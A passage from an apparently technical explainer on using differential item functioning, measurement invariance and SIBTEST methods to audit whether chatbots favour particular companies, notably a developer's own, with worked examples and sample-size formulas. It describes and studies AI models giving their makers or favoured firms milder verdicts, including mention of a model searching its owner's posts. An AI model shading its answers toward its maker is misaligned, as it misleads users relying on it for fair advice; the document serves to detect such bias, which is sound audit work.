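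| Item | Difficulty, comparison runs | Difficulty, X runs | X runs after adding 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| Anchor 2 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Anchor 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Defect allegation | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

The anchors mention neither company, so the analyst attributes their common shift of 0.5 to the prompts and adds it back. The difficulty of the allegation is then 0.6 lower for X. If each difficulty has a standard error of 0.10, the gap has a standard error of 0.14 and the test statistic is −4.2. Without this adjustment, the gap would be 1.1 and the statistic −7.8. If leniency also varied more in one group than in the other, the analyst would have to rescale the difficulties as well as shift them, which takes at least two anchors.

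A bad anchor can reverse the conclusion. Wallin and Huang's review gives an example with five Rasch items, on which the focal group's log-odds are higher by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If an analyst wrongly picks the fifth item as the anchor, the differences become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and the focal group's average trait rises by 0.8. In an audit with X as the focal group, the correct reading would be that the chatbot favours X on two allegations, but the wrong anchor would suggest that it is kinder to X in general and harsh on four of the five. Both readings fit the data equally well, so no test of fit can distinguish them.

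### The factor model

Factor analysis is an older relative of item response modelling that suits scores out of 100 or long rating scales. For each item it assumes that

response = intercept + loading × factor + error.

The factor is the latent trait. The loading is how much the response rises with the factor, so it corresponds to discrimination. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, defines the intercept as the expected response of someone at the mean of the factor. The intercept corresponds to difficulty, with the sign reversed. In a multigroup analysis, the analyst fits this equation to several groups and checks which parameters are the same in all of them.

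In an audit, the groups are the companies that the items name. This approach suits a variant of Design B in which every item in a run names the same company. The factor is how favourable the run is to that company, and a separate parameter, the factor mean, measures general favour. Suppose a chatbot scores a company out of 100 on four topics. The factor has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the comparison company, so that company's average score on each topic equals the topic's intercept.

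| Topic | Loading | Comparison company's average | X's average if its factor mean is 0.5 | X's average if only its honesty intercept is 10 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety | 8 | 60 | 64 | 60 |
| Treatment of workers | 10 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| Honesty with customers | 10 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Environmental record | 6 | 45 | 48 | 45 |

A higher factor mean raises X's score on every topic in proportion to the loading, so it represents general favour toward X. A higher intercept raises the score on one topic by more than general favour predicts, which is uniform DIF. A changed loading may not affect the averages. If the loading for the environment were 0 for X, X would still average 45 on that topic, but runs that scored X higher on other topics would score it no higher on this one, so the question would no longer measure favourability toward X. This could happen if the chatbot gives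 the same stock paragraph about X's climate pledges in every run.

X's common reputation can raise its factor mean or an intercept too, so the analyst again needs a double difference.

### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Before comparing factor means, analysts check measurement invariance in steps, each stricter than the last.

- Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same factors in every group. It fails if the four topics form a single scale for the comparison company but split into two unrelated ones for X.
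- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. A one-point rise in the factor then has the same effect on the responses for every company.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Any difference in average responses then comes from the factor means, so the analyst can compare them.

Some analysts add a further step, strict invariance, which requires equal error variances.

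At each step, the analyst checks how much worse the model fits when the new parameters are constrained to be equal. A chi-square test can check this, but in large samples it flags trivial differences. *Correcting Bartlett factor-score error for latent covariates* (2026) includes an example with 9,491 boys and girls who answered questions on identity and self-efficacy. Requiring equal loadings raised the chi-square by 13.5, and requiring equal intercepts raised it by another 146. Both increases were significant with four degrees of freedom. But the comparative fit index (CFI) fell by only 0.0003 and 0.0042. This index measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, and its maximum is 1. The paper accepts scalar invariance and reports that girls averaged 0.18 lower on identity and 0.23 lower on self-efficacy, in units of the boys' standard deviation.

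Analysts therefore rely on changes in CFI and two other indices. RMSEA measures misfit per degree of freedom, and SRMR measures the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implies. *Structural Validity and Measurement Invariance of the Scale of Oral Health Outcomes* uses common limits:

| Step | CFI falls by at most | RMSEA rises by at most | SRMR rises by at most |
|---|---|---|---|
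| Metric | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Scalar | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

The same study notes that researchers have not agreed on the best indices or limits. For a comparison of many countries, *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allowed CFI to change by up to 0.02 and RMSEA by up to 0.03 at the metric step, but kept the usual limits of 0.01 and 0.015 at the scalar step.

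The result can also depend on how many factors the analyst assumes. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured support for military AI in nine countries. At the scalar step, CFI fell by 0.015 with one factor, which fails the test, and by 0.009 with two, which narrowly passes. An auditor who treats favourability as a single trait might likewise find failures that disappear once the factor model separates, say, opinions of a company's products from opinions of its ethics.

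Passing these checks does not rule out favour on a single item. The jump of 146 in the boys-and-girls example suggests that some intercepts differed, though too little to invalidate a comparison of averages. An auditor may be looking for that kind of difference, and so has to examine the items one at a time. Halpin says DIF analysts usually skip the invariance steps because those steps do not lead to decisions about individual items. If the scalar step fails, the auditor can free the intercepts responsible and keep the rest equal, which is called partial invariance. The freed intercepts then estimate favour on particular items, and the factor means estimate general favour.

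Extreme scores cause another problem. If a chatbot gives X between 95 and 100 on every item, its answers hardly vary between runs, so the loadings for X will be small. The metric step may then fail, even though the chatbot's treatment of X is simple to describe.

Researchers rarely have good reason to assume invariance when language models are the respondents. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) argues against interpreting a model's score on a human test like a person's without first checking invariance, and gives an example of a personality test on which invariance fails. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used language models to simulate male and female survey respondents and found that metric invariance held, but CFI fell by 0.021 at the scalar step.

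### When no item is known to be unbiased

In Design B, an auditor can write anchors that mention neither company. Design A is harder because the auditor may not know which developers have ties to which companies. Without trusted anchors, the same answers can support very different conclusions. Lyu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Detecting Differential Item Functioning across Multiple Groups Using Group Pairwise Penalty*, give an example that also applies to chatbots. With ten items, the data could not distinguish a chatbot that is harsher on X in general but lenient on four items from one that is neutral in general but harsh on the other six.

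Most methods for this situation choose the explanation with the least DIF. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, define this as the explanation with the smallest sum of absolute DIF effects among those that fit equally well. In the five-item example, the correct explanation has a sum of 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and the wrong one a sum of 2.6, so the rule picks the correct one. But if the third item also had a bias of 0.7, the rule would shift every effect by 0.6, the median, because this reduces the sum from 2.1 to 1.5. The two fair items would then appear to penalise X by 0.6 each, and the three biased ones would look almost fair.

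When all items discriminate equally, the rule is sure to work if more than half of them are free of DIF. If the most discriminating item has twice the discrimination of the least, the guarantee requires more than two-thirds. Fewer DIF-free items are needed when biases for and against the focal group balance. In one set of simulations, 14 of 25 items had DIF, some favoring the focal group and others disfavoring it, and the method kept the share of false detections below the 5% target. With 500 respondents and small effects, it separated biased from fair items about as well as a likelihood-ratio test that had ten known anchors, with areas under the curve of 0.94 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

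Regularised estimation is more common. The analyst fits the model with a penalty on the size of each DIF effect, which shrinks small effects to exactly 0, and uses the items with zero effects as anchors. The usual form, the lasso, scored 0.80 in the same simulations. Its results depend on how strong a penalty the analyst chooses, and it gives no valid p-values. Chen and colleagues ran both methods on a 23-item extraversion scale that 1,432 people had completed. Their method flagged eleven items for DIF between the sexes, and the lasso flagged seven, including six of the same items.

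Robust estimation treats biased items as outliers. In the table of difficulties above, the three anchors each imply a shift of 0.5 between the groups, and the defect allegation implies 1.1. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2025) estimates the shift by giving little or no weight to items far from the rest. Here the estimate would be near 0.5, and the method would flag the allegation without the analyst knowing in advance which items were the anchors. The error in the estimate is bounded as long as fewer than half of the items have DIF, though Halpin calls guarantees of this kind quite weak. By comparison, two-stage purification fails to control the rate of false alarms when about a quarter or more of the items are biased in the same direction.

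All these methods assume that DIF is rare, or at least not mostly in one direction. Favouritism that affects every item violates this assumption. An auditor cannot confirm the assumption from the answers, but one who writes the items can make it more plausible by including more stories that name neither company than stories that name one. Wallin and Huang's review recommends trying several reasonable assumptions and reporting any disagreement between their results, instead of choosing the best-fitting result.

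A statistical model can also show false DIF if it treats a trait with several parts as a single trait. For example, one developer's models might be strict about privacy but relaxed about working conditions, and match other developers' models on general leniency. A story about a data leak at company X would then show DIF against X, even though these models would be just as strict about a leak at any other company. Anchors that cover the same topics as the studied items help to prevent this.

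### Many companies or countries at once

When an audit compares ten countries instead of two companies, analysts usually pick one country as the reference group and compare each of the others with it. The results then depend on which country they pick. Lyu and colleagues note that an analyst may find DIF for group B when A is the reference and none for A when B is the reference. Their method has no reference group and penalises the differences between every pair of groups.

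They illustrate the effect with four groups in which one item's estimated difficulties are 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0. The distances from the first group add up to 0.2, while the distances between all six pairs add up to 0.6. A penalty based on all the pairs is therefore more likely to pull the four values together, so that the item can correctly serve as an anchor. The penalty also stops growing once a difference passes a set size, which protects large, real differences from shrinkage. The method outputs clusters of groups for each item, which in an audit would show which countries the chatbot treats alike on that question.

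In simulations with ten items and ten groups of 500 respondents, four of the items had DIF. The method found 91% of the true differences in item intercepts between pairs of groups and falsely flagged 6% of the pairs that did not differ. An ordinary lasso penalty on the same pairs falsely flagged 28%. The method detected only 35% of the differences in discrimination. It currently handles only verdicts with two possible values.

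Lyu and colleagues then analysed 19 science questions from PISA, the international school test, using 6,319 students in ten countries and economies. All 19 items showed DIF, and most pairs of economies differed on more than ten of them. If that is right, the assumption that most items are fair fails for those pairs, and it is hard to know how far to trust the estimates. Indonesia and the United Kingdom tended to have the most flagged items, but they also had the two largest samples, and differences are easier to detect in larger samples. An auditor can avoid this by collecting the same number of runs for every country.

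The method of Chen and colleagues also extends to several groups. Most items must be fair to each focal group, but the fair items can differ between groups, so a set of questions could work even if every question were biased toward or against some country. With many groups, analysts of factor models often use alignment, which searches for the factor means and variances that leave the simplest pattern of differences in loadings and intercepts. Alignment does not require any item to be exactly invariant, but it assumes that the simplest pattern is the right one.

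### When the groups themselves are unknown

So far the analyst has known which group each response belongs to. But a chatbot might favour X only under conditions that nobody recorded. For example, an auditor working from an archive of users' conversations might not know what custom instructions each user had set.

Latent-class DIF methods estimate the groups from the answers. *A Hybrid Latent-Class Item Response Model* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives each respondent a probability of belonging to each hidden class. An item's intercept and discrimination can vary between classes, with a lasso penalty on the differences. The analyst fits the model with one, two and three classes and keeps the version with the best balance of fit and simplicity. Unlike the pairwise method, this model works with ratings.

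They tested the method on a 14-item scale of tough-mindedness that 4,967 people had completed online. A model with two classes fitted best, and the smaller class contained about 11% of respondents. Ten of the 14 items showed DIF of some kind between the classes, which does not fit well with the method's assumption that only a small subset of items do. Gender was the background variable most clearly related to class membership, while age and education showed no significant relation.

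Their simulations suggest that the method is better at finding biased items than at sorting respondents into classes. With 1,000 respondents and two classes, it found nearly all the biased items and falsely flagged between 1% and 14% of the fair ones, depending on the design. But with 15 items and 10% of respondents in the smaller class, it misclassified 10% of respondents. Putting everyone in the larger class would have been no less accurate. With classes of equal size, the error rate was 31% for 15 items and 25% for 50. Even with the true parameters, the error rates would have been 29% and 21%, so most of the errors came from the limited information in the answers.

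Two classes can appear even when no item has DIF. If the items work the same way in both classes, the classes reflect only an uneven spread of leniency, such as a cluster of harsh runs and a cluster of mild ones. Wallin and Huang's review recommends comparing three models: one with a single class, one in which the classes differ only in the trait, and one in which some items also work differently between classes. Even if the third model fits best, the analyst needs outside information to interpret the classes. If custom instructions might matter, an auditor who can query the chatbot directly can more simply vary and record them, so that the groups are known instead of hidden.

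## What a flagged item can and cannot show about favouritism

A DIF test will not detect a chatbot's favouritism toward company X if it is equally strong on every question. In the same way, it would miss the advantage that cricket fans have on an arithmetic test whose questions are all about cricket. When a DIF test does flag an item, the cause may be something other than favouritism.

### Favour that touches every item

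Suppose an auditor uses Design B with ten allegations. In half of the runs all ten name X, and in the other half they all name a comparison company. The allegations discriminate equally, and X's name raises the log-odds of a favourable verdict by 0.8 on each one. The results fit DIF of 0.8 on all ten items, but they fit equally well if the X runs are 0.8 more lenient and no item has DIF. Chen and colleagues show that an analyst can add any constant c to the gap between the groups' averages and subtract c times each item's discrimination from its DIF effect without changing the predicted answers. If the auditor uses a method that chooses the solution with the least DIF, they will attribute the whole effect to leniency and report that none of the ten items is biased.

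An examiner might be right to prefer the explanation without DIF, because pupils in two towns can really differ in arithmetic. In a name swap, however, the auditor wants to measure the impact itself. The auditor chose which runs got which name and used the same wordings for both, so the two sets of runs can differ in leniency only by chance or because of the name. Comparing the average verdicts measures the name's effect without a model of a latent trait. That effect still includes the influence of X's common reputation, but an auditor who reports only the DIF results will miss it.

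Cross-cultural psychologists call this kind of bias "method bias". Lancaster University's glossary entry *Method bias* (2019) defines it as score differences that are similar for all items but unrelated to the trait. Van de Vijver, in *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence*, distinguishes this bias in the instrument as a whole from bias in the concept being measured and from bias in single items, which is the only kind that counts as DIF.

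Favouritism disappears completely from a DIF analysis only if its effect on each item is proportional to the item's discrimination. Suppose X's name adds 0.6 to the log-odds on each of two allegations, with discriminations of 1 and 1.5. A rise of 0.5 in leniency would add 0.5 to the first and 0.75 to the second, leaving DIF of +0.1 and −0.15. An auditor could easily mistake such small effects in opposite directions for noise.

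### When the wrong item stands out

Favouritism on most but not all items can be even more misleading. In an invented example, X's name makes the chatbot excuse X more readily on four allegations, lowering their difficulty by 0.5 logits (units of log-odds), and has no effect on the fifth. Without anchors, the auditor has to choose a zero point, often the average shift, which here is −0.4 logits.

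| | True shift | Shift after centring on the mean | Shift after centring on the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four favoured allegations | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| The untouched allegation | 0 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Apparent general leniency toward X | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If each shift has a standard error of 0.14, the test statistic after centring on the mean is 3.2 for the allegation on which the chatbot treats X neutrally and −0.8 for each of the others. The auditor would flag only that allegation and wrongly conclude that the chatbot is harsh on X there.

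Centring on the median makes the error worse. The absolute DIF effects then add up to 0.5 instead of the true 2.0, so a method that minimises this sum gives the wrong answer. Purification also fails here, as it does when a chatbot favours X on eight items out of ten.

The auditor can solve the problem by adding anchors from outside the set. With four added stories that name neither company and are unaffected by X's name, five of the nine items have a true shift of 0, so the median is 0 and the four favoured allegations stand out. Three extra stories would not be enough, because four items would be at −0.5 and four at 0, and any zero point between them would give the same sum.

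Even without anchors, the differences between items are reliable. In every column of the table, the untouched allegation is 0.5 above the others. Verstralen (2010), in *A different view on DIF*, argues that DIF in difficulty can be meaningfully defined only by such differences. But Wallin and Huang point out in their review that a difference between two items does not show which one is biased. Two items that do not differ may also both be biased. The five allegations alone therefore support only the relative claim that, compared with its rival, X does worse on the fifth allegation than on the other four.

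### Testing all the stories about one company together

Design A can detect when a developer's models favour that developer equally on every story about it, because most of the design's items concern other companies. If company A's models are more lenient by the same amount on every story about A, the other stories still show how lenient those models usually are, so the extra leniency appears as DIF on each story about A.

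Since these effects should all point the same way, it makes sense to test the A stories as a group, or bundle. Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, developed a method for this, now known as SIBTEST. They divide the test into a valid subtest, which measures only the intended trait, and a studied subtest, which may be biased. For Design A, the valid subtest is the set of stories about other companies, and the procedure has four main steps:

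1. Count each model's favourable verdicts on the valid subtest and on the bundle.
2. Among models with the same valid score, find the difference between the two groups' average bundle scores.
3. Average these differences, giving each valid score a weight equal to the share of models that have it.
4. Divide the result by its standard error and compare it with a normal distribution.

Here is an invented example with eight stories about A and the valid scores grouped into three bands. For now, it leaves out the problem that each developer has only a few models.

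| Score on the other stories | Share of all models | Other developers' average on the bundle | A's models' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 50% | 3.5 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| High | 20% | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.68. On average, A's models therefore give A 0.68 more favourable verdicts out of eight than equally lenient models do, which is 8.5 percentage points per story.

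A bundle test can detect favouritism that is too weak to detect on any single story. If each of the eight differences is one standard error from zero in the same direction, none is significant alone. But if their errors are independent, the total is √8, or 2.8, standard errors from zero. In simulations, Shealy and Stout spread a bias over three items and halved each item's sensitivity to the source of the bias. Their test still had good power against moderate bias. With a single biased item, it did about as well as the Mantel-Haenszel test in many cases.

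Effects in opposite directions cancel when they are added up. If A's models are lenient about A's business disputes but unusually strict about its safety failures, the total could be close to zero. An auditor can reduce this risk by making a separate bundle for each suspected pattern. Stout, Bolt and colleagues worked on a similar approach to isolate the causes of DIF in the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, in *Development of a SIBTEST Bundle Methodology for Improving Test Equity*.

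SIBTEST also corrects for groups that differ in average leniency. Suppose A's models average 12 favourable verdicts out of 20 on the valid subtest and other models average 8. A model from either group that scores 10 probably did so partly by luck, and its true leniency is likely to be closer to its own group's average. If 80% of the variation in scores within each group reflects real leniency, the best estimates are 10.4 for A's model and 9.6 for the other. If each extra point of leniency adds 0.25 favourable verdicts on the bundle, A's models would appear to favour A by 0.2 verdicts even if they didn't favour it at all. The correction estimates each group's bundle average at the midpoint, a leniency of 10.0, and compares those estimates.

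No correction can make up for a badly chosen valid subtest. Shealy and Stout say that the choice of its items must rest mainly on expert opinion or on data at least partly from outside the test. A study of figure-skating judges suggests that stories about A's competitors are a risky choice for this subtest. In *Taste or Strategy?*, Liu and Shen (2026) found that judges gave skaters from their own country marks 1.73% of the scale higher than the rest of the panel did, and marked down those skaters' close rivals by 0.12% on average. If A's models are similarly harsh on A's competitors, stories about those competitors will make the models look stricter than they are, and the test will overstate their kindness to A. Harshness toward competitors may also be a form of favouritism, but an auditor should measure it separately.

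### Removing the common reputation

To remove A's common reputation from the estimate, the auditor again takes the double difference. In this invented example, two models rate the same stories from 1 to 5, and a higher rating is more favourable:

| | Stories about A | Stories about B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from company A | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Model from company B | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

The A model rates A 0.6 higher than B, and the B model rates A 0.1 higher, so the double difference is 0.5. The subtraction cancels each model's general leniency and any difference in how mild the two sets of stories are.

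With many models and stories, an analyst can get the same kind of estimate from a regression. Liu and Shen used one on the marks of 620 skating judges:

mark = judge's leniency + quality of the performance + premium for a shared country + error.

The regression for Design A replaces judges with models, performances with stories and countries with companies. Finke and Casper estimated an own-company premium this way, with added terms for the judge model and prompt template.

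The 0.5 in the table could come from the A model, the B model or both. Let r be the true difference in reputation between A and B, and suppose each model adds some favour to its own maker. The A model's gap is then r plus its favour to A, and the B model's gap is r minus its favour to B. Subtracting the second gap from the first cancels r and leaves the sum of the two favours.

If company A's model rates A 0.6 above company B, and B's model rates A 0.1 above B, the 0.5 difference could come from favouritism in either model or both. A third model with no ties to either company can help separate these possibilities. If it rates A 0.3 above B, A's model favours its maker by 0.3 and B's model favours its maker by 0.2. If it rates A 0.1 above B, the whole 0.5 comes from A's model. Both conclusions depend on the third model being neutral.

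The double difference cannot detect favouritism that all the models share. Suppose the B model also gave A's stories 3.6 and B's stories 3.0, perhaps because both developers trained on the same flattering coverage of A, or because B trained its model on the A model's answers. The double difference would be 0, even if a fair reader would rate both sets of stories equally. The method attributes any preference the comparison models share to reputation, deserved or not. Detecting shared favouritism requires an outside standard, such as ratings by people who read the stories with the names removed.

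The subtraction also assumes that a company's reputation has the same effect on every model's ratings, but this often fails near the end of a scale. Suppose two models treat A and B identically except that A's better reputation adds 1 to the log-odds of a favourable verdict. If the first model excuses B 50% of the time, it will excuse A 73% of the time. If the second is more lenient and excuses B 90% of the time, it will excuse A 96% of the time. The gaps are 23 and 6 percentage points, and their difference of 17 points looks like favouritism. On the log-odds scale, both gaps are 1, so their difference is 0.

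### Fair reasons for a flag

Even after all these adjustments, a flagged item may have an explanation other than favouritism. *Bias in Measurement Instruments* (2010), a review, uses the word "bias" only when researchers know or are studying the cause, and says that most studies can establish only DIF.

One possible cause is a second trait, such as a relaxed view of speculative harms from AI, whichever company is responsible. Suppose this view adds 0.4 points to the rating A's models give any story about AI safety, and such stories make up 75% of the A bundle but only 25% of the anchors. A's models would then appear to favour A by 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.2 points.

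Anchors with the same mix of topics would remove this effect, but whether the auditor should remove it depends on the audit's purpose. A's models treat A like other companies with similar problems, but someone who relies on them for advice about A will still get a milder answer than other models would give.

The models may also know different facts. If a court dismissed a lawsuit against A last month, a model that knows this should judge the original allegation less severely. Liu and Shen describe a related problem in skating, where judges have often watched their compatriots at home and know their ability more precisely. A cautious judge may mark down skaters whose ability they are less sure of, which gives compatriots an advantage even if the judge doesn't intend to help them.

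In Design B the name itself is evidence. An allegation of a hidden defect is more believable about a company with three previous recalls than about one with a clean record, so an accurate model should respond differently to the two names. The double difference removes this effect if the comparison models have learned the companies' records as well as the tested model has and give them the same weight.

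An item may also be flagged because people in different groups judge themselves by different standards. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, imagine a questionnaire that measures height, with the item "I would do well on a basketball team". A woman of 5.8 feet may say yes because she is tall for a woman, while a man of the same height says no because he is short for a man. The item measures height validly within each sex, but it has DIF if the analyst matches people on absolute height and none if the analyst matches them on height relative to their own sex.

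Questions about companies can work in the same way. Suppose a chatbot's opinions of environmental records average 30 out of 100 for oil companies and 70 for software companies, with a standard deviation of 10 in each industry. When a user asks whether a company has a good record, the chatbot says yes if the company is above its industry's average. An oil company at 50 gets a yes and a software company at 50 gets a no, so an auditor who matches on the absolute opinion will find DIF in favour of oil. The relative difficulty of the question is

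relative difficulty = (absolute difficulty − group average) / group standard deviation.

On the relative scale, the item's value is (30 − 30) / 10 = 0 for oil and (70 − 70) / 10 = 0 for software, so it shows no DIF. If the groups differ in their average or spread, an item cannot be free of both kinds of DIF.

Borsboom and colleagues found this pattern in a 16-item scale of impulsiveness completed by 436 psychology students. On seven items, men and women gave almost the same share of impulsive answers, although women scored higher on most of the others. Six of the seven showed DIF when the researchers matched students on absolute scores, but none did when they matched students on standing within their own sex. The wording of the items offered no obvious reason for this, so the explanation remains tentative. Still, the argument shows that DIF need not come from a second trait.

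Relative standards can also hide a difference completely. If Americans were more assertive than Japanese people, but everyone answered by comparing themselves with their compatriots, a questionnaire would show no difference between the countries. A chatbot that judges each government against its neighbours could give similar average ratings to a mild autocracy in a harsh region and a flawed democracy in a free one. An audit would then show neither impact nor DIF. Borsboom and colleagues suggest presenting items with an instruction to use a fixed comparison group, with an instruction to use the respondent's own group, and with no instruction, then comparing the results. An auditor can do this with a chatbot by changing one sentence of the prompt.

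### Cause and intent

Measuring a premium well does not establish its cause. Liu and Shen say that the 1.73% premium alone cannot show a judge's intent, because judges may share their compatriots' taste in skating or know them better. They therefore used features of the competitions that taste and familiarity should not affect. In some events a random draw decides who skates first, yet the premium was smaller for compatriots who skated later. They estimate from this that at least a fifth of the average premium comes from something other than taste and familiarity.

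The penalty on rivals was a similar clue. In the second part of a competition, judges marked down a rival who skated soon after the judges' compatriot by 0.26% of the scale, but only if the compatriot still had a chance of a good placing. This suggests something other than a general dislike of foreign styles, which would not depend on the standings.

An auditor could vary what is at stake for company A. The user might be about to cancel a contract with A in some runs and just curious about it in others. If the model's answers became more favourable to A only when A had something to lose, a difference in knowledge would be a poor explanation. The result would still not show whether anyone had trained the model to behave that way. Finke and Casper say their data cannot distinguish favouritism that a company intended from an accidental result of its training choices or a goal that the model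 developed by itself.

Reasoning traces can suggest why a model answers as it does, as when Grok's showed it searching for Musk's posts. Wallin and Huang warn against reading too much into the equivalent data from exams, such as response times. If a group difference shrinks among respondents who behaved alike, that does not prove the behaviour caused the difference.

The cause of a bias may not matter for some decisions. *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013-2016 Olympic Cycle* (2018) identified judges whose national bias was two or three times as large as all the errors of an average, fair judge. It argued that they should probably never judge again, whether or not they were conscious of the bias. A business choosing a chatbot to compare suppliers could likewise reject one that favours its maker. The business would need other evidence, such as training data or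 internal documents, to accuse the developer of planting the favouritism.

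## How many responses, prompts and models the tests need

An audit can miss favouritism if it collects too few answers. Psychometricians usually recommend at least 200 people per group for a DIF test. A chatbot can give 200 answers in a few minutes, but repeated answers from one model resemble each other, so they may provide only as much information as answers from a few dozen people.

### Recommendations from exams and questionnaires

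Much of the advice on sample size comes from simulations. In *A simulation study provided sample size guidance for differential item functioning*, Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2009) simulated responses to health questionnaires with four possible answers per item and tested them for DIF with ordinal logistic regression. To reach at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting DIF when it exists, a two-item scale needed 300 respondents per group if the DIF was moderate and uniform, while 200 were enough for longer scales. These numbers rose considerably when the DIF was non-uniform, the significance level was stricter, or a great many people had the lowest possible score.

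The review *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* found no established guidelines and suggested 200 per group as a rule of thumb for logistic regression. *Beyond the Score*, an article on certification exams for American emergency physicians, gives the same minimum for the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. That may be too few for small biases. Simulations by Mazor, Clauser and Hambleton (1992) suggested that 200 is acceptable only when severe DIF is the concern, according to *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the exam company ACT. Zwick, however, concluded that ETS could probably relax its minimum sample sizes if it adopted better rules for flagging items.

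Item response and factor models estimate more quantities, so they often need larger samples. *PROMIS-deaf profile measure*, which adapted a health questionnaire for users of American Sign Language, cites recommendations of 200 to 1,000 respondents for both kinds of model. For DIF tests that match people on an estimate from an item response model, it gives a minimum of 500 respondents in total and 200 in each group.

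The number also depends on how many parameters a test frees. A likelihood-ratio test that frees both difficulty and discrimination needs about 23% more respondents to detect a difference in difficulty than one that frees difficulty alone. In the earlier measurement invariance example with 9,491 boys and girls, if the misfit reflects the true differences, a chi-square test would need about 800 respondents in total for 80% power to detect the differences in intercepts. It would need about 12,000 to detect the much smaller differences in loadings.

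These requirements are a serious obstacle for Design A, in which each test-taker is a different language model. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried to fit a 2PL to 15 models, although the usual recommendation is at least 200 test-takers. The fit did not converge, even with a penalty to keep the discriminations reasonable. The estimated traits ranged from −15.9 to 11.1, on a scale where most values normally lie between −3 and 3.

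### A rule for one item

A short formula shows where figures like 200 come from. Suppose an auditor collects n verdicts on company X and n on a comparison company, and p is the overall share of favourable verdicts. The auditor needs roughly

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ [p × (1 − p) × (ln OR)²],

where OR is the odds ratio the test should be able to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84. An odds ratio of 1.53, the boundary of the ETS category for negligible DIF, has a logarithm of about 0.426. If half the verdicts are favourable, n is 2 × 7.85 / (0.25 × 0.181), or 347.

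| What the auditor wants to detect | Verdicts per company |
|---|---|
| Odds ratio of 1.53, half of verdicts favourable | 347 |
| The same, with a Bonferroni correction for 20 items | 660 |
| Odds ratio of 1.53, 90% of verdicts favourable | 960 |
| The same, with a Bonferroni correction for 20 items | 1,830 |
| Odds ratio of 1.89, half of verdicts favourable | 154 |

With the conventional minimum of 200 verdicts per company, the smallest odds ratio the test can detect with 80% power is about 1.75. This sample size is enough to reliably detect large DIF but not all medium DIF.

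When 90% of verdicts are favourable, the auditor needs almost three times as many responses as when verdicts are evenly split, because one-sided verdicts give little information about what affects the model's judgement. An auditor who chooses allegations on which the model's verdicts are divided therefore needs fewer responses.

The correction for 20 items is needed because an auditor who tests 20 unbiased items at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction tests each item at 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which raises z₁ to 3.02. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's method to every comparison between models, including those an analyst might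 prefer not to report. It can also calculate power by simulation when two models tend to succeed on the same questions.

Matching raises the number of verdicts needed, and the formula doesn't account for it. Verdicts within a harsh or lenient band are more one-sided than the verdicts as a whole, and some bands contain mostly verdicts for one company. With the bands in the company X example, an auditor would need about 480 verdicts per company to detect an odds ratio of 1.53, compared with about 356 without bands.

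Unequal groups also waste data. If an auditor has 100 verdicts on X and 1,000 on its rival, the test has the same power as with 182 on each. No matter how many more verdicts on the rival the auditor collects, the power will never exceed that of a test with 200 on each. *Effect of Unequal Sample Sizes on the Power of DIF Detection* (Awuor, 2008) found low power in simulations when one group was a tenth the size of the other, the samples were small and the DIF was moderate.

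Using ratings instead of verdicts can slightly reduce the number of responses needed. If a model uses all five points of a 1-to-5 scale equally often, 271 ratings per company can detect the same effect as 347 verdicts. But some of the effects an auditor cares about most require many more responses. Testing whether the odds ratio in lenient runs is 1.53 times the odds ratio in harsh runs takes about four times as many verdicts as the 347 above, or 1,390 per company. A double difference adds the noise of a second model, so detecting the double difference of 1.34 in the company X example would take about 1,470 verdicts on each company from each of two models, or 5,900 in all.

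### Ten runs of one wording are not ten people

All these figures depend on the verdicts being independent. That is roughly true of pupils in an exam, but ten runs of one prompt share the same wording, so if the wording makes the model more lenient, it affects all ten verdicts.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 when runs of the same wording are no more alike than runs of different wordings, and 1 when they are identical. For a model that gives favourable verdicts half the time, a ρ of 0.5 means that two runs of the same wording agree 75% of the time instead of 50%. If the auditor runs each wording m times, the variance of the average verdict grows by a factor called the design effect:

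design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent responses that would carry as much information as those runs.

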